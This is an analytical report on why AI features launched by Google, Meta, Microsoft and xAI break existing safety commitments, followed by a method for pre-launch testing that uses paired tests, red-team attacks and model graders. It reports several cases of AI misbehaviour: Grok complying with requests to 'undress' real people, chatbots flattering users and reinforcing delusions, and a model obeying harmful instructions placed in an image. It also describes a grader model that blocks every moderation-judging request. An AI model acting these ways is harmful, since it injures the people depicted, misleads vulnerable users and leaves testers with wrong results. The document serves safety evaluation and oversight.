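In Australia, industry groups draft safety codes and the eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, decides whether to register them. The groups wrote a code for search engines on the assumption that a search engine returns links. While the Commissioner was considering it, Microsoft and Google announced that they would add generative AI to search.

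On 1 June 2023 Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered five codes for other parts of the industry but held back the one for search and asked for a new draft. She later described the old version as "clearly no longer fit for purpose". She accepted the revised code that September, and it took effect in March 2024. Search engines must now take steps to keep child abuse material out of their results, including AI answers, and to stop people from using built-in AI to generate it. The code also covers terrorist material and extreme violence, but not false medical advice or damage to reputations.

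The regulator caught the problem partly through luck. If the companies had announced their plans a few months later, she might already have registered a code that covered only links. The EU and UK rules avoid this timing problem because the duty to reassess comes with each new feature, but they rely on the company to recognise that the feature is important enough.

### Conflicts that remain unsettled

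Google's defence in Munich, that an AI Overview is only another way to display search results, could cause AI companies trouble with regulators. If the defence is right, AI Overviews plainly belong in the search engine's risk assessment under the DSA. A company that tells a court its chatbot is just part of the platform would find it hard to tell a regulator that the chatbot is a separate service.

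A company must still assess risks under Article 34 even if generated text counts as its own speech and loses the liability protection given to hosts, because the article covers risks from the design of the service, whoever writes the words. The company could therefore lose a defamation case over an AI answer and also face a fine for failing to assess the feature that produced it.

These rules can still fail to cover accurate answers. The Munich publishers won because the claims about them were untrue or lacked a factual basis. As companies, they had no right to delisting under data protection law. The Munich ruling concerned invented scams, so it would be little help to a person whose old bankruptcy reappears in an AI answer. That person would have to rely on the right to delisting.

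## Why companies launch features that break their own rules

X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, but X's published risk reports never mentioned Grok. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, attributes this account to two unnamed sources.

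Companies can break a control by accident because of separate teams, competition, thin staffing, hidden technical dependencies or rules written only for users. They may also weaken a protection on purpose because they want to grow or object to the restriction.

### Separate teams

Two professions work to keep AI features safe. Responsible AI specialists deal mainly with the model, for example by improving its training data and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, while trust and safety staff write and enforce the product's rules. Kelley and colleagues note that trust and safety teams have historically reacted to harm after it occurred, but increasingly try to influence product design. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) calls the two fields "often-siloed", but adds that their practitioners work closely together.

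If the groups have different managers and rulebooks, each can assume the other has covered a gap. Suppose a model team checks that an image generator refuses requests for nudity, while a moderation team checks that its software catches known abuse images. Both checks pass, but nobody has tested whether the generator will edit a holiday photograph to show a stranger in a bikini.

Something similar may have happened at X. Its safety teams had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact with concerns, even though xAI owned X. This is specific evidence of a barrier between teams, but it comes from two anonymous people, and neither company responded to the Post's detailed questions.

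Meta's case is better documented. In March 2024 a Meta employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for parental controls that could turn generative AI off, but "GenAI leadership pushed back", citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. New Mexico's attorney general obtained the message for the state's lawsuit against Meta, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The employees who wanted the controls knew what the AI group was planning but lacked the authority to overrule its leaders, so better communication would not have been enough.

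Having testers and developers work closely together can also weaken the testing. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who attack AI systems to find their faults, reports one tester's concern that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults that follow from the training, and may miss an attack that an outsider would try.

### Pressure to launch

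A company quickly notices the effects of delaying a launch, because a rival may win its users, but the harm from a broken safeguard may appear months later and fall on someone who doesn't use the product.

The strongest evidence of launch pressure is a recording of a Microsoft meeting, quoted in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (March 2023). In October 2022 Microsoft reorganised its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, then told the team that pressure from Microsoft's two most senior technology leaders was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move elsewhere. The article also reports that when Microsoft relaunched Bing with AI, it told investors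 that each percentage point of search market share it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

The recording shows that competition affected the team, but not that haste caused a particular control to fail. The closest example is Bing Image Creator, which launched in a few countries in October 2022. The ethics team had warned in a memo that prompts with an artist's name could produce pictures almost indistinguishable from that artist's work, and had proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool without blocking them, while Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Even if the employees are right, imitating an artist's style was mostly a new harm, and the memo doesn't mention an older Bing rule that the tool broke.

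Meta's incentives also favour speed. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reports that the company evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy. However, Krieger left before Meta added its AI chatbots.

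Competition can also lower the standard a company sets for itself. An anonymous participant in *Organization Matters* described a company that didn't want to be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". If every company takes that approach, the standard falls whenever the least compliant company lowers its own.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial competition leads companies to put making a product engaging ahead of its wider effects on society, and that they neglect research into the safety of deployed systems. It draws on 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, but notes that companies increasingly keep their findings private. A shortage of published research could therefore mean that companies are doing less of this work or just publishing less of it.

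Launch pressure alone can't explain what happened with Grok. xAI's rivals faced it too, but the largest AI companies had typically placed strict limits on editing pictures of real people. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike" other image-editing services.

### Small safety teams and automated reviews

Companies may underinvest in safety because its successes are hard to see. *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (Atlantic Council, 2023) warns that focusing too much on harms can make trust and safety look like a "cost center" that doesn't deserve more money. A small team then has to choose which launches to examine and which risks to leave for later.

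xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals such as OpenAI. Vergnolle attributes this figure to internal documents, but the Post's article, which she cites, attributes it to two people. It is therefore an anonymous estimate, although a specific one.

The team was also responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. It was separate from X's moderators, so we can't use the figure to work out how many people were available to stop sexualised edits on X. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one building models that detect abuse, spam and risks to children. That suggests the company thought it needed more staff, but it doesn't show that the shortage caused the failure.

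Microsoft reduced its ethics and society team from about 30 people in 2020 to roughly seven in October 2022, then eliminated it in March 2023. Most of those who left in the October reorganisation moved to other jobs in the company, and Montgomery said that product teams would take over more of the work. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said its overall investment in responsible AI was growing.

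One former employee said that people would read the principles from Microsoft's responsible AI office and not know how to apply them to their products, and that the ethics team's job was to show them. If the product teams didn't replace that expertise, Microsoft could have had more money and people devoted to responsible AI but fewer people who could turn a principle into a working control.

Meta has changed both how it reviews risks and how many people do the work. Previously, human assessors had to approve a feature before it could reach billions of users. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and required safeguards. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. People would still review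 some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", auditing the results and keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Krieger warned that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

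Both accounts could be accurate if most of Meta's changes are minor, such as moving a button. But the system may classify a serious change as minor. Suppose Meta conducts 20,000 reviews a year and automates 90% of them. If 1% of the automated reviews miss a serious risk, 180 risky changes could launch each year without human review.

In October 2025 Meta told employees it would lay off more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The company said it needed fewer roles because its automation had improved. Meta also cut 600 jobs from its AI division that week (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*).

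By March 2026 Meta described the new system as a success. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that AI usually does "a first pass" and experts check its accuracy. Protti argues that the system finds problems while engineers are still writing code and lets experts concentrate on difficult cases. These benefits are plausible, since tired reviewers can miss things too, but Protti gives no error rates for the old or new reviews.

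Automated reviews also don't explain Meta's early decisions about chatbots and teenagers, because Meta released its AI companions in early 2024, more than a year before it began expanding the automated system.

### Dependencies that nobody recorded

Engineers can break a control by changing something that seems unrelated to it. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes how this happens in machine learning. Technical debt is the programmer Ward Cunningham's metaphor for the extra work that shortcuts create later. For example, a team that skips tests or documentation to launch sooner will spend more time on maintenance.

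A machine learning model combines many inputs and learns how much weight to give each one. If the usual values of one input change, the importance of all the others may change as well. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It also applies to the choice of training data, the model's settings and the threshold at which the model acts.

Suppose an email company's scam filter relies heavily on spelling mistakes. The company then adds an AI writing assistant, and scammers use it to correct their messages. Spelling no longer distinguishes scams from ordinary email, so more scams reach the inbox. The filter hasn't changed, and the team that built the assistant may not know that the filter relied on spelling.

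Another danger is what the Google engineers call an undeclared consumer, a system that uses another system's output without that system's owner knowing. Imagine a forum's classifier scores posts for hate from 0 to 1, and a new chatbot avoids quoting anything above 0.8. The moderation team retrains the classifier, and hateful posts that used to score above 0.8 now score 0.7. The team lowers its own threshold to match, but it doesn't know about the chatbot, which starts quoting those posts.

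The chatbot team could protect itself by using a frozen copy of the old scores until it had checked the new ones, but the copy would gradually go out of date. An AI search feature that works from a fixed copy of the web index faces the same trade-off.

The Google engineers blame some of these problems on too much separation between research and engineering roles, and recommend putting both on the same team. That could undermine the independence testers need, unless the company keeps them off the combined team.

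The paper is strong evidence that the mechanism exists, because it draws on experience with live systems. It doesn't measure how often the problem occurs, and it predates today's language models. Linking the mechanism to a particular failure requires internal records that companies rarely publish. For instance, Microsoft blamed CW1226324 on a code error without explaining whether a change elsewhere had caused the error.

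xAI's explanation for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 fits more closely, because the company blamed outdated code. Sculley and colleagues warn about old experimental code that remains in a live system, and cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes apparently because of it. However, the explanation for Grok's posts comes from xAI alone, and Musk gave a different one.

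### Rules written for users

Most moderation rules are written for users, so it can be unclear who is responsible when the company's own software breaks one. Moderators might treat the output as a fault for engineers to fix, while the engineers assume that moderators will remove it.

X's old rule on intimate images didn't fit Grok, but xAI may still have had people responsible for Grok's output and lost some of them just as the risk increased. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced their departures in early December 2025, the month image editing became available to everyone on X. A report carried by the television station KEYT names two of the three as Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Norman Mu.

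A company can extend its existing rules to text its own model writes. Google did this on paper when it applied its general content policies to AI Overviews. It also built core safety systems, including SafeSearch, into the feature.

Making someone responsible for the policy only partly solves the problem, because that person can still approve a bad rule, as happened with Meta's chatbot standards.

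### Failures by choice

The Meta documents also contain the best evidence that a company considered and rejected a restriction. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults romantic AI characters who were under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that such characters sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become the main way teenagers used the companions.

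According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and emphasise "choice and non-censorship". He wanted adults to be able to have "racier" conversations about sex. According to messages from March 2024, employees were working on romantic chatbots for users under 18.

A company can reasonably decide to let adults discuss sex with a chatbot, but that doesn't justify offering romantic chatbots to teenagers or denying parents a way to turn them off.

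Meta accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking" the documents and pointed out that even these showed Zuckerberg opposing explicit chatbots for younger users and underage romantic characters for adults. Zuckerberg wrote none of the quoted messages, so they are second-hand accounts of his decisions. They are still much stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection, because employees wrote them at the time and two of the senior objectors are named safety officials. But they don't show that Zuckerberg approved the passage in the chatbot standards that Meta later called an error.

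Documents also indicate that xAI wanted Grok to produce sexual material. In spring 2025, xAI asked employees who helped train Grok to sign a waiver acknowledging that they would work with sexual content. The Post obtained a copy and confirmed it with two former employees. It also verified instructions telling Ani, one of Grok's animated companions, to be sexual and jealous.

These documents concern sexual content in general and don't show that xAI wanted Grok to undress real people without consent. The evidence for that is mostly anonymous. One person who worked on the image generator recalled often seeing requests to "undress" someone from spring 2025 onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Users had also complained publicly, including in a June post that received more than 27 million views. If these accounts are accurate, xAI had about six months' warning before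 the surge.

One of KEYT's anonymous sources said that at a meeting shortly before the controversy, Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Two people told the Post that Musk had also promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok.

The Grok app grew rapidly during the controversy, with average daily downloads 72% higher from 1 to 19 January 2026 than in the same period in December. This growth doesn't establish a motive, because a company can benefit from an accident. Vergnolle nevertheless concludes that Grok's safeguards were "removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

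Musk said that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes produces something unexpected, which xAI then fixes. That might account for some of the worst images, but it's a poor explanation for the many cases where users simply asked Grok to put someone in a bikini.

### The argument that failures are rare

Companies also argue that even a very good safeguard will sometimes fail when billions of people use a product. In May 2024, after AI Overviews had given some bizarre answers, Google's *AI Overviews* post reported content violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. At that rate, a billion such queries would include at most about 140 with a violation.

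Google's defence is a serious one, because screenshots of bad answers don't show how common such answers are. Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake. But its figure includes only the violations it found, and its post doesn't explain how it looked for them or give a baseline from older search features.

Wrong answers are far more common than one in 7 million. The AI company Oumi, working for the New York Times, tested AI Overviews on 4,326 searches and found that 85% of answers were correct with one Google model and 91% with a newer one, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google said the study had "serious holes". The results are consistent with Google's figure, which counts content policy violations, because an answer can get a date wrong without breaking any policy.

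The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) repeats an estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would produce about 51 million wrong answers an hour. The estimate therefore seems to assume that every search produces an AI Overview, though not all do.

Meta's lawyer made a related argument to the New Mexico jury in February 2026, saying the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that some harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). That is an honest warning about imperfect enforcement, but it can't excuse harmful output that the company's own rules allow. The argument also doesn't fit Grok's sexualised images, which were far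 from rare.

### Telling oversight from choice

A company's records should differ depending on whether a failure was an oversight or a choice. In an oversight, nobody who could have stopped the launch should have known about the failure in advance. If the company chose to accept the failure, its files may contain a warning, a proposed safeguard and a dated decision to reject that safeguard. The code history can also show whether engineers removed a safeguard or never built one.

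Google's answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" looks like an oversight. Before launch, Google had red-teamed AI Overviews and tested it on typical queries and a share of real searches. But almost nobody had asked about eating rocks, and one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geology software company had republished. Google later limited satire and user posts in its summaries. This account comes from Google, and an internal warning about satire would be evidence against an oversight.

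Meta's rejection of parental controls looks deliberate, because employees proposed the controls and recorded the refusal. It is less clear whether X chose to allow Grok's image edits. X's managers apparently received warnings, but no public document shows how they responded. They may have wanted the edits, accepted the risk or failed to read the warnings properly. Even that last failure would be worse than an ordinary oversight, because the safety teams had done their job.

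Lawsuits can reveal such records, as New Mexico's did, and Virginia's and Oregon's may do the same for Musk's companies. Juries can also rule on intent. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately designing addictive products that harmed a young user, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). That verdict doesn't settle whether any company deliberately weakened an AI safeguard.

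Nearly all of these cases became public because something went wrong, which makes it hard to tell what caused the failures. If eight out of ten failed launches took place under intense pressure, but so did eight out of ten safe ones, pressure wouldn't help predict which launches will fail. Former employees who talk to reporters may also be unhappier than those who stay silent, and lawyers select the documents that help their case.

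*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this bias by reviewing 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. The review found that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, but practitioners still lacked training, consistent organisational support and tools suited to their daily work. This makes it more likely that organisational problems extend beyond the companies in the headlines. However, 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is better evidence of the obstacles employees face than of which ones cause a safeguard to fail.

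## Turning existing commitments into tests before launch

A company doesn't need to know why safeguards tend to fail before it can look for failures in its own product. It can take the promises the product already makes and check whether the new feature keeps them. The work has six steps:

1. List every commitment, with its source and an owner.
2. Rewrite each one as a statement that a test can prove false.
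3. Build test inputs from past enforcement cases, removed web addresses, labelled files and similar records.
4. Run the same inputs on the old surface and the new one.
5. Have people judge the outputs, helped by model graders whose accuracy they have measured.
6. Compare the results with launch thresholds, which should be strictest for the most severe harms.

Suppose a company is adding an AI assistant to its email program. Customers can label a message "Confidential", and the company has promised that no feature will show the text of such a message outside the message itself. So the program's search page shows a two-line preview of an ordinary message but only the subject line of a confidential one. The assistant will answer questions about the user's mail, so it has to keep this promise too.

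### The commitment inventory

Commitments can be found in public policies, statutes, customer contracts, court orders, settlements with regulators and the text beside a setting. Engineers can find more by searching the code for every place where an older feature checks a label, a blocklist or a user's age, since somebody probably added each check to keep a promise.

The email company's entry for the label rule might look like this:

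| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Customer contracts and the help page on labels |
| Owner | Head of information protection |
| Old surface | Previews on the search page |
| Existing control | Search software reads the label before it copies any text |
| New surface | The assistant's answers |
| Known exceptions | Subject lines, which the search page already shows |

The owner needs the authority to stop a launch, which the Meta employees who wanted parental controls lacked.

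A full inventory could be very long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's, and divided Bluesky's policy into 177 rules. If Meta's rules are about the same length, it has roughly 1,500 of them, not counting laws, contracts and settings. Few companies could test all of that before every launch, so most would have to start with the commitments whose failure would do the most harm.

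### Statements that can fail

A promise to "respect confidentiality" is too vague to test. The email company could instead write: "When a user asks the assistant about their mail, the answer contains nothing that appears only in the body of a Confidential message." One leaked figure would prove that statement false. The wording also settles questions the original promise left open. For example, the assistant may mention a subject line but may not paraphrase the body.

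Google advises developers to write their content policies in great detail, with exceptions and examples. It warns that if a policy is poorly defined, the people rating a model's outputs will disagree so much that the developer can't easily tell whether the model meets the standard.

Methods for turning such statements into tests are older than today's chatbots. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, which applied an idea from software engineering to programs that process language. Instead of reporting one accuracy score, developers test specific behaviours. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes three types of test in CheckList, all of which suit the label rule:

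- A minimum functionality test covers a simple case. The tester puts a confidential message in the inbox and asks about it directly.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the result. The tester moves the message to another folder or translates it into Polish, and the assistant should still withhold the text.
- A directional expectation test changes something that should affect the result. The tester removes the label, and the assistant should now answer.

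In one user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. In another, a team found new bugs in a commercial program that had already been tested extensively. That program only had to identify the sentiment of a text, so its answers were easy to check automatically. An assistant's answers are much harder to check this way because it can leak a secret in many different words.

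### Building the inputs

The company's own records are a good source of test inputs. A search engine can rerun the queries that used to return pages it has removed from its results, then check whether the AI answer links to those pages or repeats their claims. A social network can use posts that its moderators deleted. It should also include posts that moderators restored on appeal, because the new feature shouldn't block those.

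The email company can't test with its customers' real secrets, so its testers can write fictional messages and plant a different fact in each one, such as a sale price of £4.17 million. Software can then search every answer for the planted facts, while people look for paraphrases such as "just over four million". Microsoft 365 for IT Pros did this in its "Project Bunny" test of Copilot, but with only one message. A launch test needs many more, spread across attachments, long threads, shared mailboxes and every folder, including the two where Microsoft's rule failed in CW1226324.

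For each message labelled confidential, the test also needs an unlabelled message with similar text that the assistant should be willing to discuss. Otherwise, an assistant that refused every question would pass.

Past cases mostly record what the old controls caught, so some inputs should come from people trying to get around the rule. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find faults, found that one model usually refused written requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions appeared on an image (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). For the label rule, a tester might therefore put the planted fact in a scanned page attached to a confidential message.

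Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a well-aimed attack can provide. Suppose an attack would succeed 90% of the time against a risky system but only 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the harm in question occurs about once in 1,000 prompts, one failed attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that produce no harm. The percentages are illustrative, and few testers will know the real ones. Attacks also don't show how often ordinary users will encounter a fault, so testers should report attack results separately.

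The law limits some tests. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested chatbots against six of the seven kinds of harm in a Canadian bill but left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status.

### Testing the product that users will get

Testing a model through its programming interface, or API, is cheaper than testing the finished product, but the results may not apply to it.

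*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann et al., 2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026, using identical prompts through the API and the chat website. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, but some gaps were much larger. One test measured whether a model sided with whoever was telling the story, even after the researchers had reversed who was in the wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better on this test through the API than on the website.

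The researchers tried to close the accuracy gap by adding publicly circulated versions of the websites' system prompts to the API requests, but this made almost no difference. The gap could also mislead a company choosing between models. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but lost to it on the website.

Testing through the API doesn't always make a model look better. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations in which a simulated user brought up conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. The website version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way.

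Steel and colleagues tried to extract harmful content over several turns of conversation. They succeeded 62% of the time through ChatGPT's API and 38% of the time in its app. But the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API, so they couldn't tell whether the app's extra safeguards explained the lower rate. With Gemini, they succeeded 62% of the time through the API and 67% in the consumer product.

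None of these researchers could be sure that the API and the website used the same model. This makes it hard to tell what caused the gap, but it matters less for a launch decision, because users get whatever the product serves. The studies also tested chatbots, not inboxes or search pages. An email assistant adds retrieval, permissions and labels, which a test of the model alone would not cover.

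Tests need to cover languages too, as Copilot's uneven election block showed. English isn't always the best protected, since Steel and colleagues' attacks on one Gemini model succeeded 77% of the time in English and 47% in French. Location can matter even when the words stay the same. In their 13-language study, Lipphardt and colleagues sent political statements in German to Gemini 2.5 Flash from several countries. It refused or gave evasive answers about 74% more often for queries from India than for those from Brazil.

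The email company would test the label rule on the version of the assistant that customers will receive, with the same filters and settings. Testers would ask questions in every supported language and use translated label names. They would sign in as the mailbox's owner, a colleague with delegated access and an administrator. A social network would need teenage and adult accounts, and a search engine would need users in countries with different removal rules.

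The company should also test both surfaces at about the same time. Kirgis and colleagues found that one API model's behaviour reversed within two months, so if the company compares new results with last spring's, it could mistake the effect of an unrelated update for an effect of the new feature.

### Graders that read the written policy

Software can find a planted fact, but somebody has to judge the paraphrases. People can't read every answer in a large test, so many testers use a second model as a grader.

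A company may not have enough labelled examples to train a classifier for a new feature. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that instead classify content according to a written policy. *Shieldstral* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describe compact models that also accept custom rules. The email company could give such a model its one-sentence statement of the label rule, the confidential message and the assistant's answer, and ask whether the answer broke the rule.

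In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends policy-reading models when a subject is highly nuanced, examples are scarce, or good explanations matter more than speed. Its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. Speed matters less in a test before launch than in a live filter, so policy-reading models may suit testing better than live filtering.

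Majumdar and colleagues measured how well general models can apply a platform's policy. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts themselves and compared their labels with those of several models. On a random sample, the best model, Gemini 3.5, found 67% of the harmful posts, while Bluesky's own system found 12%. But 45% of the posts Gemini flagged were harmless, whereas Bluesky's system flagged no harmless posts. A model with this accuracy would be useful as a grader whose verdicts people check, but a poor basis for deleting posts automatically.

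The models flagged roughly half as many posts, and were more accurate, when they received detailed rules as well as the names and short definitions of the banned categories. This supports the advice to write exceptions down before testing.

A model may not follow a policy it is given. In the study, Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, did much worse than the general model it was built on, and it still did worse when given Bluesky's full policy. A company can test for this by changing one rule, such as allowing the assistant to reveal dates, and checking whether the grader's verdicts change accordingly.

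### Checking the graders

Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a test when failures are rare. Suppose 55 of the assistant's 5,000 answers break the label rule, compared with 10 of 5,000 search previews, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. It will flag about 99 of the assistant's answers, only half of them correctly, and about 59 of the previews. The assistant's answers will appear to fail less than twice as often as the previews, although they actually fail five and a half times as often.

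People therefore need to review everything the grader flags and a random sample of what it passes. They should also measure its error rates on answers they have already judged without seeing its verdicts. Those answers must include enough failures to show how many the grader misses.

Two model graders aren't an adequate substitute for human review. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared API and website answers to 100 sensitive statements to see which answer held back more. For ChatGPT, one model grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the website more restrictive in 78% of cases. A second, GPT-4o, put it at 18%, and two people working together put it at 3%. All three found the website more restrictive than the API overall, but they disagreed on the size of the gap.

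The graders' judgments can also match each other but differ from people's. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. When the two models judged whether Gemini's paired answers were similar, their kappa was 0.85 with each other but only 0.30 with the human judgments. The researchers had also wanted to use Gemini as a grader, but it blocked every request to judge moderation on safety grounds. A company that uses a grader for abusive or sexual material should check for the same problem so that it doesn't count blocked requests as passes.

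Human judgments aren't a perfect standard either. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade every reply for behaviours such as flattery and escalation. The correlation between their overall scores was only 0.52, and each agreed more closely with the model grader than with the other person. Graders should disagree less about the label rule than about a rule against "harmful advice", because they can check an answer against the planted fact.

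### What 5,000 pairs can show

After people have corrected the grader's mistakes, the email company's results look like this:

| | Search preview keeps the rule | Search preview breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant keeps the rule** | 4,940 | 5 |
| **Assistant breaks the rule** | 50 | 5 |

The assistant fails on 1.1% of the inputs and the search page on 0.2%. The difference is 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.2, so the assistant is clearly worse even at the low end.

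McNemar's test is designed for paired results like these. It ignores the 4,945 pairs in which both surfaces passed or both failed. If the two surfaces were equally reliable, the other 55 pairs should split about evenly, but they split 50 to 5. The test statistic is the square of the difference divided by the total:

(50 − 5)² ÷ (50 + 5) = 36.8

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 36.8 or more about once in a billion tests.

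Some textbooks say to subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) advises against this because it makes the test too likely to miss real differences. It recommends the mid-p version of the test, which also works well when few pairs differ.

In this example, treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give nearly the same confidence interval. The main benefit of pairing is that it identifies the 50 messages that the search page protected and the assistant leaked. Suppose all 50 are drafts, and the test included no other drafts. Then the assistant leaks every confidential draft in the test, but does better than the search page on the other 4,950 messages, failing five times rather than ten.

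The overall rate of 1.1% therefore depends on how many drafts the testers happened to include. If they had included 500, the rate would have been about 10%. A company should report results for each folder, language and account type as well as the total.

Small tests can miss a serious regression. If the company had tested only 200 pairs and three had failed on the assistant alone, the difference would not have been statistically significant under McNemar's test. But the assistant would have leaked 1.5% of the messages, and the true difference could be as high as about 3 percentage points. A manager who took "no significant difference" to mean "no difference" would launch the assistant despite this risk.

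### What a clean result can show

Engineers then fix the fault with drafts, and the assistant passes 3,000 new trials without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes a rule for medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. Applied to the assistant, the rule puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of trials, which is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the assistant would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

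This "rule of three" assumes independent trials, so asking about the same message in 3,000 ways would reveal much less than asking about 3,000 different messages. The company also needs new messages, because rerunning the original 50 drafts would show only whether the engineers had fixed those.

Kaur shows that a modest test reveals little about rare failures. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a harm occurs in 0.1% of answers or half as often. Getting no harmful answers from 520 prompts is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so that result barely distinguishes the two. By Kaur's formula, the team would need about 4,600 prompts with no harmful answers before that result became only a tenth as likely at the higher rate. To distinguish a 1% failure rate from half that rate, about 460 would be enough. Companies can therefore test for common failures fairly cheaply,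 but they cannot afford enough ordinary prompts to test for very rare ones.

A model's answers to the same prompt can also vary, so a prompt that passes once may fail later. A curious employee could easily ask 20 times, and if each answer independently has a 1% chance of leaking a confidential message, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small Llama model 20 times on each prompt, with varied settings. A single answer matched the majority result for only 92.5% of prompts, and using three answers raised that to 95%. A confidentiality rule needs a stricter standard than the majority result, because an assistant that leaks a secret in one answer out of 20 has still leaked it. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that harmful answers appeared even at settings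 that reduce randomness, and that testing each prompt one to three times can miss them.

Repeating a prompt helps only with failures that occur at random. The fault with drafts would appear every time, so the testers would have learned more by testing another folder than by repeating the prompt. When they do repeat prompts, they should give both surfaces the same number of attempts so that the new surface doesn't have more chances to fail.

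### Launch thresholds

A company should set its thresholds before it sees the test results, because managers under pressure to launch may accept whatever failure rate the tests show. The right threshold depends on how much harm a failure does and how often people will use the feature.

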